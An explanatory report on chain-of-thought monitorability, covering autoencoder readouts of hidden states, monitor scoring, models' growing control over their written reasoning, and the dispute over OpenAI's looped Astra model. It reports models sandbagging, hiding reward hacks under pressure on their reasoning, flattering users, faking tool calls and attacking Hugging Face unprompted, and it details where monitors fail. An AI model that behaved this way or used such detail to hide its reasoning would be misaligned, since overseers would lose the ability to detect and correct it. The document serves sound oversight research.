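Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does. Suppose a state records only that a prompt is formatted like a benchmark, but the verbalizer always describes such states as "the model believes it is being tested". The reconstructor can learn to turn that sentence back into the right vector, so the reconstruction error is small even though the sentence is false. They add that Anthropic's three checks can't rule this out, because a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results.

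NLA descriptions contain many false statements. The Decoder reports that claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, while claims about specific details were right 24% of the time. These figures cover claims about the input text, which a reader can check. Nobody can measure the error rate for claims about the model's thoughts in the same way.

Descriptions can also be incomplete. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a short but important detail may account for very little of the variance. On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions mentioned awareness less often than the model's own writing did, and even descriptions of tokens next to a written statement of awareness didn't mention it.

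Several checks can catch some of these errors.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the description or translate it into French | Reconstruction gets only slightly worse | The NLA is probably not using a hidden code, but its plain meaning may be false |
| Delete one claim and reconstruct again | Deleting true claims does more harm on average | The effect is too noisy to judge a single claim |
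| Look for the same claim at nearby tokens | Repeated claims are more often true | A systematic error would also repeat |
| Edit the description and steer the model with the change | Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" works about half the time | The state influences the output, but the description may still misname it |
| Look for independent evidence | The faulty training examples turned up | Such evidence may not exist |

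Tests with known answers are more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model couldn't otherwise report.

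But better reconstruction didn't always make descriptions more useful. All the test scores rose over the first 100 rounds of training, but scores for dating books and for naming a plausible method behind an unwritten mathematics answer then fell while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers made descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims during a short final phase, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. None of their changes helped an NLA to identify whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which an overseer might want to know.

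### Cost and coverage

These NLAs describe models that reason in text, so their results may not carry over to continuous thoughts or loops. The verbalizer first learns from summaries of the text before each state, but the only text before a continuous thought may be the question. The verbalizer could then learn to restate the question convincingly, and readers would have no written steps to check its output against. For looped models, Wang and Reid's results suggest that a tool trained on one loop may fail on another.

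NLAs also take a lot of compute to run and train. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing CODI's six continuous thoughts would take about 3,000 tokens, 120 times as many as the 25-token chains they replace. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

| Method | Preparation | Cost of reading | What it can miss |
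|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a written chain | None | One input token per token written | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Vocabulary projection | None, or fitting a lens on sample prompts | About one or two matrix multiplications per state | Ideas with no single word, and content beyond a lens's range |
| Probe | Labelled examples | Almost nothing | Every property except the chosen one |
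| NLA | Training two copies of the model | About 500 generated tokens per state | Other layers, and details that hardly affect reconstruction |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the states over a stretch of text and described the average. This made it easier to detect that a model was inventing facts over a long passage, but harder to recover a secret word that was prominent at only one point. A developer monitoring activations could instead run probes that need little compute on every token and use an NLA only on the states they flag, though the NLA would then not be used on any states the probes missed.

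## Measuring whether written reasoning can be monitored

A written chain of thought can be read without a decoder, but it helps an overseer only if it reveals what the model is doing. A chain is legible if a reader can follow it, faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and monitorable if it lets an observer predict something about the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has to work out how many pens are in 17 boxes of 24, and copies the answer from a file it wasn't supposed to open.

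| What the model writes | Legible | Faithful | Reveals the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408" | Yes | No | No |
| "The answer file gives 408, so I'll use that" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same admission in a private shorthand | No | Yes | No |
| "File: 408", with nothing on how it found the file | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A monitor can therefore succeed with an incomplete chain, as long as the chain includes the relevant part. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain isn't fully faithful, but any monitor that knows the product can still follow it. The researchers consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement for a safety tool, and difficult or impossible to measure.

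Published faithfulness scores depend heavily on the test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. But Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

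### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor receives some record of a model's work and has to predict a fact that the experimenters can establish independently.

| Type of evaluation | What the experimenters do | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and compare its behaviour with and without the change | Evidence that the change affected the answer |
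| Process | Choose problems with only a few valid solutions and have experts list them | Which solution the model used |
| Outcome-property | Measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests | Signs that the output will have that property |

The suite's metric is called g-mean², after the geometric mean. In its usual form, the geometric mean for a classifier is the square root of its true positive rate times its true negative rate, so squaring it leaves the product:

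g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases left unflagged)

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 coding runs. A monitor flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest runs. Its score is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 80 runs but would score zero, and one that flagged runs at random would score at most about 0.25.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 24 runs with the hint and 6 without, the hint's effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing this by 0.8, the rate with the hint, gives 0.75, so the hint accounts for about 18 of the 24 answers. The metric uses this ratio because a perfect monitor would find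 no trace of the hint's influence in the other six.

Chance can also distort the score. Even when an intervention has no real effect, almost half of all measurements will show a small positive one, and the original study kept every problem that showed a positive effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to test whether the effect is statistically significant and the remaining 40% to compute the score.

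The correction overturned one of the suite's results, an apparent fall in monitorability during a long reinforcement learning run on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the problems showed a usable effect from about step 600 onwards. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for a motive. Because a falling score can mean that the behaviour has become rare, developers should report the number of usable cases alongside the score.

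### Longer chains and smaller models

In nearly every setting that OpenAI tested, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final output. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. One exception was a test based on Scruples, a set of ethical judgments, where monitors rarely detected that a model was agreeing with the user to please them.

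More text can help even after the model has answered. OpenAI's researchers kept the original reasoning in context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the model's new chain of thought rather than its direct answers to the follow-up questions.

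However, a chain of thought can also make a monitor less suspicious than it should be. In a simulated security exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra had to spot violations by GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed a much larger share of violations when it read the full chain of thought as well as the log of actions. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or give the number of logs, so it is unclear how often this would happen elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to test any monitor with and without the chain, and to use a monitor from another family where possible.

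OpenAI also tested whether model size affects monitorability. It pretrained a series of models over a hundredfold range of compute, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability, measured on GPQA-Diamond, the 2025 AIME and Codeforces programming problems.

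A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the capability of a large model at low reasoning effort, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing the steps down. However, the small model needs more inference compute in total and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax.

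The experiment is more informative than a comparison of commercial models, because the models in the series had the same reinforcement learning data. But OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model's results did not fit the pattern of the others. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, so the tax could be larger on unfamiliar work. A small model with a long chain of thought may also respond too slowly for some products.

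A company that runs a large model at its lowest effort setting to save money is choosing the combination of model size and effort that gives a monitor the least reasoning to read. It could first compare that setup with a smaller model at a higher effort setting, measuring accuracy, cost and g-mean² on its own tasks.

### Pretraining loss and no-CoT capability

The trade-off between size and effort reflects no-CoT capability, or how much a model can do without writing. This capability seems to improve as models get better at the basic task of pretraining, predicting the next token. The standard measure is the loss on text held back from training:

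loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)), summed over the N tokens of the text

Perplexity is exp(loss), so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 0.91 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

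Better prediction could plausibly improve silent reasoning because people often leave out their working. A document might mention 17 boxes of 24 pens and then give a total of 408, without showing the multiplication. A model can assign "408" a high probability only if it works out or remembers the product within a single forward pass. Pretraining on such text therefore rewards calculation that isn't written out.

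OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026, examined how the stages of development affect monitoring. It covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. The researchers used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability (a model's control over its own written reasoning) as proxies for monitorability.

| Factor | Effect |
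|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower loss improves no-CoT capability |
| Architecture | Some changes improve no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise CoT controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can raise CoT controllability |

They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. This forecast is more pessimistic than OpenAI's from December 2025, when two large reinforcement learning runs had caused no meaningful loss of monitorability. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI had scored monitors directly and warned that much larger runs could turn out differently.

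The researchers call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. CoT controllability is usually measured with harmless instructions, so the results may be weak evidence of whether a model could hide a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. A rise in either proxy is best treated as a reason to repeat the direct tests.

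In December, the LessWrong writer draganover (2026) gathered data from several sources in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and found that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how capable the finished model is without a chain of thought. The post adds that architectural changes such as looping can raise this capability further. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally.

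The correlation alone can't show that lower loss causes the improvement, because newer models usually also have better data, more compute and further training. OpenAI's series of models is stronger evidence on this point because the later training data was the same for every model. But the models with more pretraining compute were also deeper and wider, so the series didn't separate the effect of loss from that of size.

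Loss also does not determine how capable a model is overall. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher. Much of that gain presumably came from learning to reason in writing, where a monitor can see it. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If two models are equally capable overall, the one with the lower loss is therefore likely to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A developer can't detect this difference from an ordinary benchmark score.

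In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that losses are difficult to compare between companies because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's evaluation set and tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. draganover wants every frontier lab to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete without written reasoning, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Those figures would also inform the dispute over how much unwritten reasoning to allow.

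A developer without access to the loss can directly measure how well a model performs without a chain of thought by using the three-way test, which compares performance with no chain, with filler and with a full chain. The tasks should resemble the misbehaviour that the monitor has to detect. If a model can plan a harmful action equally well without writing out its reasoning, the absence of suspicious text is weak evidence of good behaviour.

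### Control over the written chain

In March 2026, models seemed to have little ability to alter their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

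Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction, and often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat better. Telling a model about the monitoring raised its score slightly. Prompts optimised for compliance transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI concluded that CoT controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but didn't know why it was so low or whether it would stay low.

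The ability soon proved easy to train. In work for the evaluator METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control, whose tasks differed from the training examples, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The models still failed more than 90% of the time, but the result suggests that their low initial scores were due more to a lack of practice than to a lack of ability.

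By September, controllability was no longer low in OpenAI's models. The table shows scores from the GPT-6 Astra system card, as reported in the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The scores cover only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because a longer chain has more chances to break an instruction.

| Model | Instructions followed in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
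| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Because the chains had similar lengths, shorter reasoning can't explain Astra's score. The change is also much larger than the one METR produced by fine-tuning. A model that follows six in ten such instructions may be able to change many other features of its reasoning, though these tests don't measure whether it would do so to pursue its own goals.

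The studies found different effects of reinforcement learning on controllability. In the March study, the score of one version of OLMo 3 fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. The difference may come from the tasks. OLMo was learning mathematics and was rewarded only for its answers, so nothing encouraged it to control its wording. Training on a broader mix of tasks could reward following instructions in general, and the model might then also follow instructions about its reasoning. If so, developers should measure controllability after each stage of training, since it is hard to predict whether it will rise or fall.

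Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol in direct tests, particularly in some settings where the context indicated that its reasoning was being monitored. OpenAI says this doesn't mean that Astra routinely deceives users, and the model did better than its predecessor on several other safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags. This is encouraging, but less so the more those flags depended on a monitor reading the model's reasoning.

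In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal and says the results show that other auditing methods are important. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Kaplan says Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 also controls its reasoning better than earlier Claude models.

Low controllability may never have been universal. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on CoT-Control than any model available in autumn 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. The claim needs confirmation because it comes from a brief forum post with a single chart.

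Cheng also quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon that tested the effect of applying optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought. In a small run with this pressure, which wasn't part of any product, the share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning roughly tripled. In a comparable run without it, the model mentioned them about as often as before. The result supports OpenAI's stated practice of avoiding such direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models.

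### What compression removes

Training can also make a chain less informative even when nothing pushes the model to hide something. TokenSkip and similar methods keep the text that helps the model reach its answer, which may not be the text a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

The researchers trained the model for 200 steps on difficult science questions, rewarding correct answers and penalising long ones. The penalty applied only when all eight of the model's attempts at a question were correct. Another model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

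| | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.794 | 3.958 | 3.869 |
| After 100 steps of compression | 3.617 | 3.910 | 3.734 |
| After 200 steps of compression | 3.480 | 3.872 | 3.628 |

The score fell only modestly for the amount of compression. On a set of GPQA questions, the median chain shrank from 681 tokens to 230, a compression ratio of about 0.34. Compression did more obvious harm to the model's performance, with accuracy on the AIME falling from 77.9% to 58.8%. The score is also a general rating of how complete the chain looks, and doesn't measure whether a monitor would catch a particular kind of misbehaviour.

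### Rewarding informative chains

Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore the lost information with further training. Their objective is I(O; Z | X), the mutual information between the chain of thought Z and the output O, given the prompt X. It measures how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) had introduced this objective as an addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues train on it in a separate stage, with no reward for solving the task.

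For each prompt x, the model produces n chains and outputs. The reward for chain z_i and its output o_i is

reward = (1/|o_i|) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) × Σ P(o_i | x, z_k))]

where the sum covers all n chains and |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when the output is much more probable after its own chain than after the others.

In the pen problem, suppose that one chain reaches 408 and another mistakenly reaches 398. The model gives the one-token output "408" a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second. The average is 0.5, so the first chain's reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the model gave "408" a probability of 0.9 after both chains, the reward would be zero, because the answer wouldn't depend on which chain the model wrote.

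Maximising this reward alone could encourage a private code, in which an innocent word stands for a particular answer. The researchers therefore limit how far the probability of an output *after a given chain* can move from the original model's, keeping the change, measured by χ² divergence, near a budget ε. They also cap the highest quarter of rewards for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the least informative chains. Training uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about how to satisfy a particular one.

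In the pen example, a chain that contained only "408" could earn as much reward as one with the full calculation, because both predict the output equally well. The method encourages complete working only indirectly, for instance when the output includes an explanation as well as an answer.

In practice, it recovered part of what compression had removed. These are the results for the model compressed for 200 steps, with ε = 1.

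| | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost monitorability recovered | 56.3% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| Token savings kept | 80.2% | 82.2% | 72.5% |

Compressing the model less would have achieved much of this. Judging by the scores after 100 steps, stopping halfway would have avoided about 44% of the loss on all three benchmarks. The new training recovered more than that on GPQA-Diamond, about the same on MMLU-Pro and considerably less on the AIME. The token savings were nearly equal on the GPQA questions used to measure chain length, where the median chain was 315 tokens for the half-compressed model and 311 for the recovered model.

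The published scores are also inconsistent. In a comparison with a simpler version of the reward, the recovered model scores 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the 3.480 given for the compressed model it started from. The two figures may come from separate rounds of grading, but the recovery percentages are uncertain until someone reconciles them. In the same comparison, concentrating on the least informative chains did better on every benchmark than rewarding the average chain.

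The extra training didn't reduce accuracy, and it raised the compressed model's AIME score from 58.8% to 64.2%, still far below the original model's 77.9%. Compression had increased CoT controllability, and the extra training changed it little. After an adjustment for chain length, the original model followed 3.2% of instructions about its reasoning, the compressed model 6.1% and the recovered model 7.0%. A developer who shortens chains should therefore check controllability as well as readability.

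The method may be more useful for models that have not been compressed. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and had two monitors predict, from part of its chain of thought, whether the response would be unsafe. On three safety benchmarks, the monitors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose by 3 to 11 percentage points after training. A probe on the model's hidden states improved by 3 to 9 points and was more accurate than either monitor before and after training.

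The researchers also repaired two models whose reasoning had become less informative for reasons other than compression. Monitors then caught a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour, and the models misbehaved less often. The researchers call the improvement in detection revelation, because the chain exposes what the model was already doing. They call the improvement in behaviour replacement, because the model switches to a different chain and a different action. In the repaired coding model, most of the improvement in behaviour came from replacement. The model began to write different chains, and its earlier version would also have written correct code if given those chains.

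## Deciding how much reasoning may go unwritten

A developer who moves reasoning out of text may get a faster or cheaper model, but loses some ability to check what the model is doing. Developers find this trade hard to refuse because they keep the savings, while the harm from missed misbehaviour also falls on other people, and because they may lose customers to competitors that accept it. The questions of whether developers need shared limits and what those limits should measure became urgent when OpenAI built loops into GPT-6 Astra.

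### The 2025 position paper

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued for protecting written reasoning in a position paper. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and its four endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. They signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, as did three people on the other side of the later dispute: Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project.

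"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" argues that readable chains of thought are an imperfect but valuable safety check, and that developers could lose them without meaning to. More reinforcement learning might make the wording drift away from English, and training the chains to look harmless might make them a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. New architectures might also let a model stop writing its thoughts down, and the paper cites Coconut and the looped model of Geiping and colleagues as examples.

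They asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They said a developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might think about whether to proceed, and should document the decision if it released the model. They didn't ask for a ban on such architectures, and they warned that a firm promise to preserve the chain in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

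In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, went a little further in an issue brief. The brief recommended that developers prefer architectures that need a written chain for long serial reasoning, at least until other methods of inspecting a model give similar insight. It qualified this with "all else equal" and added that other considerations may override it.

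### Neuralese in AI 2027

Many people know the word "neuralese" from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In the story, a company called OpenBrain has thousands of copies of its model Agent-2 doing AI research, and in March 2027 they find a way to add "neuralese recurrence and memory" to the model's text scratchpad. The model can then think in vectors, as Coconut does, without writing anything down. Astral Codex Ten, whose author worked on the forecast, explains that the scenario treats this as a prelude to AIs that escape human monitoring.

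A looped transformer is a weaker version of the same idea. Its loops normally end when the model writes a token, whereas in the story hidden reasoning can continue from one token to the next without limit. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore describes looped transformers as far from the scariest form of neuralese.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why a company wouldn't loop a model until it had solved the whole problem. Each extra loop uses computation that could have produced more written tokens, and at some point writing tokens becomes the better use of it. Models also learn to reason partly from human reasoning, which exists as text, and nobody has a comparable supply of reasoning in vectors. The first reason should last, but the second holds only until someone finds a better training method.

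### The Astra dispute

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable, but most of the early reaction concerned the use of recurrent depth itself. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Many researchers did regard it as a red line, but the published norms were only a request to document the decision and a preference with an exception.

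Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't deny using recurrence. He also wrote that monitorability was getting worse, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Some critics softened, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true and now thought that the increase in opaque depth was minor.

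In *An Alien Mind* (September 6), Pachocki (2026) named three causes of the decline. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing their reasoning down. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes Pachocki promising at the launch event to withhold scaling if monitoring fell below a certain level.

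Neither promise gave the level, so outsiders can't tell how close the further decline in GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

OpenAI's November study complicates Pachocki's first statement because it lists some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without a chain of thought. That finding and his statement can both be true if Astra's loops had only a small effect. The study's summary gives no estimate of how much of Astra's decline came from its architecture.

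By then OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that they had been pressing inside the company for industry-wide commitments on monitorability. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for this. OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information and denies that the decision concerned safety complaints. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

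### Precedent, other causes and fragility

Greenblatt worried mainly about what would follow Astra. He accepted that the model probably still relied on written reasoning, but thought the natural next step was to scale up the hidden reasoning until little was written down. He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators from Redwood and the evaluator METR relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. The models had also faked some of their tool calls. Greenblatt argued that with more hidden reasoning, they could have constructed a consistent false account.

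The incident is better evidence that the chain of thought helps people investigate an attack than that it helps them prevent harm. Readable reasoning can help stop an attack only if someone is reading it at the time, and a reply to the LessWrong post quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI had trusted its sandboxes and only later began monitoring its training runs and evaluations.

Shlegeris feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI stopped. He urged Pachocki to help write an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Adler also wanted companies to jointly rule out the most dangerous forms of training. These arguments don't depend on Astra itself being dangerous, so Pachocki's figure doesn't refute them.

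If Pachocki is right about the causes, a ban on loops would leave most of the problem in place. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts his account in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). He accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline was larger than earlier trends predicted. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems of about 30 minutes without a chain of thought, whereas Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from its general ability. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a mistake in training or architecture could be fixed, while a decline caused by intelligence alone would continue with every better model.

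Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the whole strategy, arguing that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term backstop and that coordinating everyone around it would give false comfort. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thought a slide towards a large number of loops would be very bad.

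Achiam and Shavit are partly answering different questions. A developer can plan not to rely on written reasoning in later models and still refuse to make the reasoning of today's models harder to read. Achiam's argument is a reason to reject any plan that relies only on written reasoning, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's plan comes close to doing so.

### Is a loop worse than a layer?

Pachocki's defence assumes that a loop is no worse for oversight than the same number of extra layers. This seems right at equal depth, because both designs run the same number of layer steps before writing a token. The LessWrong post's author guesses that the looped design might be slightly easier to monitor, since reusing the weights limits what it can compute. One reader replied that it could instead be harder to monitor, because loops make some operations easier to learn.

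Whether a factor of two is small is another matter. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer as

layers × (4 × ⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the hidden state, n is the length of the text in tokens and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 100 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 operations. Running all its layers twice gives 17,200, slightly more than any open model that reasons in text by the same count. They note that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years, so doubling the depth by looping is equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

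Hidden reasoning could increase by a larger factor than depth. The LessWrong post cites experiments suggesting that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought, though it calls the figure uncertain. At that rate, doubling the layers would let a model do tasks about six times as long. Loops probably add less. If running a block twice is worth about 1.4 separate blocks, as it was for text prediction in Schwethelm and colleagues' trials, the tasks could be a little over twice as long. These estimates are crude, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 rather than with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. Still, they suggest that loops could explain a good part of the jump that puzzled Mowshowitz. Sheffield and colleagues also consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause.

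The comparison with layers also ignores that loops are easier to add. Extra layers make pretraining slower and more expensive, and a developer can't add them once the model is in use. A looped model can be trained mostly at a low loop count and run at a higher one later. Geiping and colleagues' model worked at 64 loops although training had rarely used that many. But Ouro got worse beyond the four loops it was trained with, so a model may need to be prepared for extra loops during training.

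Published models give some reason to doubt that companies will soon use hundreds of loops. Geiping and colleagues trained with an average of 32, Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. The LessWrong post takes this pattern from a literature summary by Claude Fable, and the post's writer hadn't read most of the papers. The writer guesses that Astra has three or four loops.

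Finally, a small number of loops per token limits the total hidden depth only if the loops start afresh at each token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) points out that this condition can fail when loops share a key-value cache, as in the memory-saving version of Ouro. In a 100-layer model with two loops and a shared cache, each token could add about 100 layer steps to the hidden path, or about 100,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens. Pachocki doesn't specify whether his figure covers one token or the longest hidden path through a whole response, which is the more useful figure for oversight.

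### Rules that outsiders could check

*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* (2026) favours letting a model feed its reasoning back to itself only as natural language. This rule is simple, and everyone can see when a company breaks it. But it would forbid a 60-layer model run twice and allow an ordinary 120-layer model, even though both have the same depth. The other proposals allow some hidden reasoning and measure how much there is or what it does.

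| Rule | When an outsider could check it | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on serial depth | Before training | The architecture, or reliable testimony about it |
| Published no-CoT results | After training | The model with its written reasoning switched off |
| Monitorability threshold | After training and each major update | The full, unedited chains of thought |
| Proven substitute for reading the chain | After training | The model's hidden states, and test cases with known answers |

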